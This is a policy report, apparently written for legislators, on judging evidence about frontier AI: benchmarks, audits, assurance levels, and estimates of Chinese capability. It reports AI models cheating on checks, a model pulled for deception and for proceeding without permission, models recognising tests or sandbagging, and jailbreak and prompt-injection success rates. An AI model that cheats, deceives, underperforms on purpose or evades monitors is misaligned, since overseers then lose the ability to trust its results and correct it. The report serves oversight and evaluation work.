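Cheating also matters outside tests, because a model that cheats to pass a check in a test may do the same in real work. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. A range this wide is hard to attribute to chance, so a government department choosing between these models would have good reason to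 ask about their cheating rates.

The exact percentages are less dependable. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test, gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, and the next best model 39%. Both tests rank Grok and a Gemini model near the bottom, but they clearly give models different opportunities to cheat. One of CheatBench's creators also told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. So a cheating rate describes a model's behavior under particular instructions and in particular situations.

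Gray Swan argues that the target cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an agency whose agents had 10,000 such chances a day would get about 80 dishonest results daily.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Even honest, correctly marked scores may be a poor guide to how well a model will do a job. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied for the top score. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and that none of the models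 met the full standard on any task.

A score of 65% here doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. The best models also averaged 65% in the October round, and Hong and colleagues explained afterward that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have earned their points on the easier requirements.

The 17-point gap also warrants caution. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. If the November round was about the same size, two tasks that Fable did perfectly and Astra failed completely would be enough to produce the gap. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right. Removing such tasks is sensible for tracking progress, but the average then leaves out some work that AI can already do.

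Another test of professional work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because the tests cover different work. Epoch's test required research, writing and graphics, while GDPx covers the fields its creators think are most valuable for frontier models and deliberately leaves out government.

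A single index hides differences between a model's skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. By late October, Fable 5.1's overall score was 166, up from 164, so a law that used such an index as a threshold would have to specify which edition applies. Legislators worried about hacking should ask for results on hacking, and those asked to fund AI in a benefits office should ask for results on that office's casework.

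### How much a clean record proves

The evidence for a safety claim is often a run of trials without a failure. By a statistical rule called the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from the chance that a system passes every trial by luck. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%.

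| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures the claim still allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | About 30 | Up to 1 million |
| Under 1% | About 300 | Up to 100,000 |
| Under 0.1% | About 3,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Under one in a million | About 3 million | Up to 10 |

The number of trials needed to test for rare disasters quickly becomes impractical. GPT-6 Astra's physics problems cost about $2.33 each on average, and at that rate 3 million trials would cost roughly $7 million. A government could afford that, but it would have much more trouble writing 3 million realistic and meaningfully different tasks and checking the results.

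One failure in 300 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is under about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the tester reports every trial. A developer whose model fails 1% of the time could run 14 separate batches of 300 trials and have about an even chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to show a committee.

The trials must also be independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. Running ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 results but covers only ten situations. GLM's sign error, which spread through several physics problems, was one mistake that the scoring counted more than once. In a test for cheating, a clean record across 25 scenarios would rule out only a cheating rate above about 12% in other scenarios of the same kind, however many times the testers repeated each one.

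### When someone is looking for the failure

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what people will ask in real use, and attackers don't ask at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. Three hundred ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it, and even a million might. But an attacker who finds that request can send it every day and share it with other people, and the model will give the dangerous answer nearly every time.

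In a 2025 competition that Gray Swan organised and the UK's AISI hosted, participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules. A single attempt succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and nearly every attack had worked after ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. A single-attempt result can make an agent seem safer than it is against repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent with an 80% chance of resisting one has only an 11% chance of resisting ten (0.8^10).

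Some defences have improved a great deal since then. Gray Swan's December tests included attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they cover only the attacks Gray Swan tried, and someone may soon invent a more effective one.

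Fable 5's safeguards had already faced thousands of hours of attacks when Amazon's researchers found a way around them. The new classifier's high success rate against Amazon's technique does not measure how well it will block the next one.

Legislators learn more about safeguards from the effort an attack took than from a failure rate. They can ask how long a skilled team needed, what access it had, and whether it was still finding new weaknesses when it stopped. If the team found its last three weaknesses in the final week, there are probably more.

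### Questions a model has already seen

If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, the model may repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out. This usually makes the model look more capable than it is. In a safety test, it can make the model look better behaved than it is, because the model may have learned the right response to those particular prompts.

Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems to avoid this, and asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. They still couldn't rule out a leak, because some experts had used AI tools while solving the problems. Most of the models scored about the same without web access, although many problems depended on formulas from research papers, which suggests that these models remember a lot. The problems are now available for download, so a high score from a model trained next year will be weaker evidence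 than Astra's was.

Keeping test questions secret helps, but then outsiders can't look for errors in the answer key. One compromise is to publish some sample questions, let cleared reviewers check the rest, and replace the questions regularly.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Such a model could follow the rules in a test and break them in deployment.

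If a model recognises every test, even 3 million clean trials show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% may reflect real honesty, or it may partly reflect an ability to recognise Gray Swan's scenarios, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Evidence of ability is much less affected when a model recognizes a test. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. The problem for capability tests is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. A model might underperform because its training rewarded doing so, or a developer might arrange it to avoid a restriction. Either way, the result looks like an ordinary failure.

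Testers can look for both problems, though no method is conclusive. They can make tests more like real work and compare the results with records of actual use. A model that does well at every part of a task but fails the whole deserves closer examination. Further training on the task may also reveal an ability that prompting did not. Until these methods are more reliable, good behaviour in a test that the model probably recognised should count as weak evidence.

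### Models that change after the test

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it and people use it differently. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

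Even a change that improves safety can make earlier test results out of date. After Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5, earlier measurements of the model's safety needed updating. Measurements of its usefulness to programmers did too, because the classifier caused more false alarms. The name "Fable 5" alone doesn't identify what the testers examined, so a test report should also record the model version, filters, tools and computing limits. Officials can then tell whether the product in use is still the one tested.

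### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Because testing is slow and uncertain, drafters often rely instead on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, it doesn't depend on a tester's skill, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming.

But the figure measures only the computation used to train a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. In his December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. This is how most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, could stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations in the July FRONTIER Act. If methods improved threefold each year,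 a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below a threshold fixed at today's level.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders can't reliably estimate it. Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers draw these thresholds, so a regulator would want to see the training records. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training compute also leaves out the computing, tools and scaffolding that a model gets later, which can all change what it can do.

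According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models instead of counting operations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a base model is one that hasn't had the further training that turns it into a product. Perplexity is a more direct measure of ability than a count of operations. But the score depends on which text the testers choose, and it doesn't include whatever the model gains from later training.

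The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities instead of by fixed compute thresholds, and the boundary also moves as models get new tools and permissions. This describes the problem better, but a developer can't know whether it is covered until someone has tested its model. A statute could use compute to determine which models are tested first, let officials add others that perform unusually well, and require that judgments about danger be based on the test results.

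## Who does the checking and what access they need

A tester can only report on the version of a model that the company lets it examine. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

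### Four kinds of checker

A legislature can rely on the developer's own staff, a private auditor, a government testing office, or government evaluators who work inside the company.

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Security clearance | Who pays | Reports to | How it can be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Potentially everything | Best on its own models | Only staff the government has cleared | The company | Executives and the board | Launch deadlines, pay and shares |
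| Private auditor | What the contract allows | Strong but scarce | Only if the government sponsors it | Usually the company, sometimes donors | The company, and the public if the contract permits | Wants repeat business or continued access |
| Government tester | What developers volunteer, unless a law requires more | Strong, in small teams | Available | Taxpayers | A department or minister | Political pressure and small budgets |
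| Government evaluators inside the company | What the law grants, day to day | Depends on what the government can pay | Available | Taxpayers or a levy | A regulator | Grow too close to the staff around them |

Developers' own staff sometimes stop a release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But a model that deceives its users is also a poor product, and a company would find it harder to hold back a dangerous model that customers wanted. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A legislator who hears that a safety team reviewed a model should therefore ask what the team recommended.

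Government testers don't rely on the company for money, but they depend on politicians. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

The United States already stations government inspectors inside its largest banks and its nuclear power plants, where they can see problems developing. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners, while admitting the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic's evaluators come from private organisations and are there by agreement.

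### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text.

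Anthropic worries that details of its models' design could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. The concern is reasonable, and METR has agreed to keep the team's work from its other researchers. But these details could matter for safety, for example if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

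Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier for evaluators who will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A company could truthfully say "outside experts reviewed our model" in any of these cases.

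In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support much of the article's criticism.

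If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). These limits matter because an employee may know about a problem that managers have missed or do not want to disclose. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

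Apollo's publishing rights are better than its access to people. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

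Evaluators also need enough time. The outsiders who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes audits that check a developer's claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get some of this work.

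They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. A company may control its public model well while running a riskier one internally. The Hugging Face incident, for example, involved an unreleased prototype. A company may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and good security on the public website won't help if a thief can copy the model from a research server.

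The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each row adds to the access in the rows above.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Non-public access | What a good result supports | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Testers found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out, actual company practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
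| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data, computing records, incident records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Anything outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion |
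| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by several teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects but falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't examine everything.

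A legislator who receives an audit report should check its assurance level before reading the conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so a finding of "no evidence of concealment" means very little. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could get a better report by withholding evidence of problems.

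The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in an evaluation partnership. Together that is at least $400 million a year. The partnership presumably covers much more than an audit of this kind, but the difference is a good reason not to base a budget on the paper's figures alone.

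### Safety cases

Auditors need a specific argument to check. A developer can provide one in a safety case, which argues from evidence that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. The developer breaks that overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Engineers use safety cases for other dangerous technologies.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI has this kind of structure. The overall concern is whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

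- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Separating the claims makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no known subversion attempts is weak evidence that there were none if monitors can't detect them. A model that recognises tests would also weaken the second claim. Adding up four apparently favourable findings would therefore overstate the case.

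OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. This improves on a single review before launch, because employees' use can also cause harm.

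OpenAI writes the safety case, runs the review and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Its internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. The people who write a safety case are trying to show that the model is safe, so they may overlook evidence that it isn't. An outside auditor should be able to read the full case, repeat some of the tests and write the best argument against it. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of the case.

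### Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

Even a thorough audit is of limited use if the company then deploys something else. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single number in the model's weights (its trained parameters) changes the string completely. The tester records the hash of the tested model, and an inspector later computes it again from the file on the company's servers. If the hashes match, the inspector can be confident that the files are identical.

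Hashing is a mature technique that takes little computing power, but a match doesn't prove that the hashed file is the one running in the company's product. A match also covers only the files that the inspector hashes. GPT-5.5's weights could have matched in April while its filters were different, and AISI's unanswered question was about the safeguards. The hash should therefore also cover the filters, standing instructions and software settings. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to run faster, also change the hash, so the company would have to register each version.

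Signed logs can record which version was running and when. The company's computers sign each entry with a secret key and include a hash of the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. An outsider has to keep regular copies of the latest hash, because otherwise the company could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. The outsider can then check whether anyone has altered the entries those copies cover, but not whether the entries were true or whether the company recorded everything. Digital signatures are mature, but Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure for AAL-4.

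Secure hardware can provide evidence about what a computer is running. Some chips measure software as it loads and sign a statement of the result, called an attestation, with a key the manufacturer built in. This can prove that a particular chip loaded the approved model and filters, as long as the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has tampered with the chip. It gives the inspector no information about chips the company has not declared. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of confidential testing on secure Nvidia hardware, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Attestation across a frontier company's data centres is still a research goal.

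An auditor without access to the servers can put the same questions to the public product and the tested model, then compare statistical patterns in the answers. This may reveal a significant change to the weights. Brundage and colleagues say that the method's limits need more study, and that there has been little research on whether it would reveal a changed filter or instruction.

For now, a legislature could require the tester to record hashes of the model and its safeguards, and give inspectors the right to make unannounced checks that the running system matches them. These checks would catch accidental changes and make deliberate substitution riskier, though still possible.

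### The capacity of CAISI and AISI

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year government loan. AISI has a little under $90 million, almost six times that figure, and more than three times the staff.

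CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it is hard to tell from that total how thorough they were. Transformer reports that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's greater resources probably explain the difference, but the companies write these documents, and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but no law requires developers or the rest of the government to follow its advice.

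If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, as estimated, CAISI's entire annual appropriation would pay for at most ten. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

### Should audited companies pay their auditors?

More money would not solve every problem with government testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the government struggles to hire testers who could earn more in industry. Private auditors can offer higher salaries and change their methods faster than an agency can. Customers and insurers could also rely on the same audit instead of each investigating the company. And if there are several auditors, a president can't silence them all with an order to one office.

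Developers would usually choose and pay these auditors, so an auditor that finds too much might lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditing but acknowledge that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They also say that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work.

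One option is to limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from any single client. In other fields, the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. But there are only about five leading American developers, and an auditor whose only clients were those five, paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. It would need other clients to meet the limit, or the limit would have to be higher.

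A body that inspects the auditors could help too. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for company accounts after the Enron scandal. An AI version could have a second auditor repeat some of the work and could withdraw the licences of auditors who did it badly. Auditors, who already have a reason to keep their clients happy, would then also have a reason to be careful. But the body would take time to set up, and its inspectors would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

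Auditors can also get their funding from sources other than the companies they audit. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, although David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. A committee should ask both Accenture and Anthropic whether they have other business with each other.

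Payment is only part of the problem, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access. Under a stronger arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, a regulator would choose the auditor, and the law would guarantee access. The regulator could still face political pressure, so the auditor should also be free to publish its findings and report directly to the legislature.

With so few developers, a government might not need a market. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent with so few companies to assess. This argument is persuasive for tests that need classified intelligence, but less so for work that depends on scarce specialists whom CAISI can't afford. Government testers could sensibly do the national security work, while auditors chosen by the regulator examine the company's records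 and daily practice.

### A public summary with a secret annex

Publishing some findings would help attackers, and other findings rely on classified intelligence. A tester could put these in a secret annex and publish a summary of the rest. A summary can still be useful. For example, legislators learned from AISI's finding about GPT-5.5 that specialists had defeated the safeguards in six hours, but not how they did it.

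The summary should identify the version tested, the level of assurance, the main conclusions and anything the testers could not examine. It should also state whether the secret material would change a reader's view. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

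The relevant committees should receive the annex at the same time as the department, as they do with weapons test reports. The annex should separate classified intelligence from company secrets, so that aides without a security clearance could read the company material under a confidentiality agreement and only the intelligence would have to stay in a secure room. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified intelligence in model testing don't yet exist in usable form, so Congress would have to set them up before the first report arrived.

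Someone also has to make sure the summary is fair. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate had fewer caveats than the classified one. To prevent a repeat, the law could require the testers to sign the summary and to state their findings in it with the same confidence as in the annex. If the department insisted on removing a caveat, the testers could tell the committees which one and why they objected.

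## Checking claims about foreign AI

The most common argument for moving quickly is that if the United States slows its own companies down, China will gain a dangerous lead. American auditors can't inspect Chinese laboratories, but the argument combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Question | What outsiders can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind is China? | Released models, by testing them | Models that laboratories keep private |
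| What can it build? | Large data centres and chip production, roughly | Smuggled chips, rented computing, who uses a site |
| What does it intend? | Published research and public statements | Secret plans, and decisions nobody has made yet |
| Would American delay change the gap? | How much Chinese developers have gained from American models | How they would respond |

### How far behind Chinese models are

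Testers can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

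Estimates of how far a foreign model trails American ones can depend heavily on the choice of test. In April, DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind leading American models, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. V4 scored 90% on a public set of science questions and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on CAISI's private software test V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the private test may measure a skill that DeepSeek neglected. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so V4's poor results were not the reason it chose them.

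To turn scores into months, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then looks for an older American model with about the same ability. "Eight months behind" therefore means that V4 is about as good as the best American model of eight months earlier, not that DeepSeek will catch up in eight months. The difference in ability can also be larger than eight months sounds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's scale and V4 scored 800, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

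Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

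These figures cover only models that testers can use. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind. It would add about two months to that estimate, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. That adjustment is plausible, but outsiders can't rule out that a Chinese laboratory has a much better model it hasn't released.

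A single measure of how far a foreign model lags can also hide the ability that matters most. In July, British and American testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step practice attack on a corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The practice network had no defenders, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. A hospital with such a system needs to worry about K3 even if K3 is far behind the best American models. The testers were less certain about K3's overall hacking ability because they had to estimate it from one benchmark.

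### What China can build and what it intends

Training and running advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. In November, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

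Epoch's researchers count and measure the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much electricity the building can use. Parked cars and signs that fans are spinning help them judge whether a building is operating. They then use Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips are inside. For Horinger, they calculated a cooling capacity of 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of which were running. They compared this with the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and its backup generators (230 megawatts).

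The method is still rough. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that a building's estimated capacity can be off by a factor of two depending on fan speed. When Epoch mapped American sites, it was 80% confident that the true figure lay between 66% and 150% of its estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. If the same range applies here, and Horinger is at the top of it and Colossus 2 at the bottom, Horinger would still have only about 16% of Colossus 2's capacity.

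But evidence from one site reveals little about a whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented Western computing. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services seem to need, was 2.8 million. The close match gives only limited support to either figure because the second depends, as ChinaTalk admits, on a guess that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

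All of these totals are uncertain, but the United States is clearly ahead. IFP estimates that it has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide. American export policy could narrow this gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A committee that hears a warning about Chinese capacity should ask whether the estimate behind it includes such exports.

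Outsiders can learn much less about intentions. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on papers that Chinese academics and companies published between 2024 and 2026. Such papers are useful because they don't come from American companies, and they can show that some researchers want military uses, but not whether Beijing would use a lead to attack anyone or would slow down if Washington did. Officials who say what a rival "could" do, as in the missile forecasts of the 1990s, have not said how likely the rival is to do it.

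### The allegation of "industrial-scale" copying

In a memo by science adviser Michael Kratsios on 23 April 2026, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) pointed out that, around May, the public debate still relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were the victims.

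In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, as well as 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days. The Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is good evidence that one group was running them.

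The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much a Chinese model improved. Anthropic can count the questions but has to infer how the answers were used, and some exchanges served a purpose besides improving a model. Moonshot, for example, allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's.

On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies' statement adds much more weight to the accusation if they gathered their own evidence than if they mostly repeated what American AI companies told them, and a committee can ask which they did.

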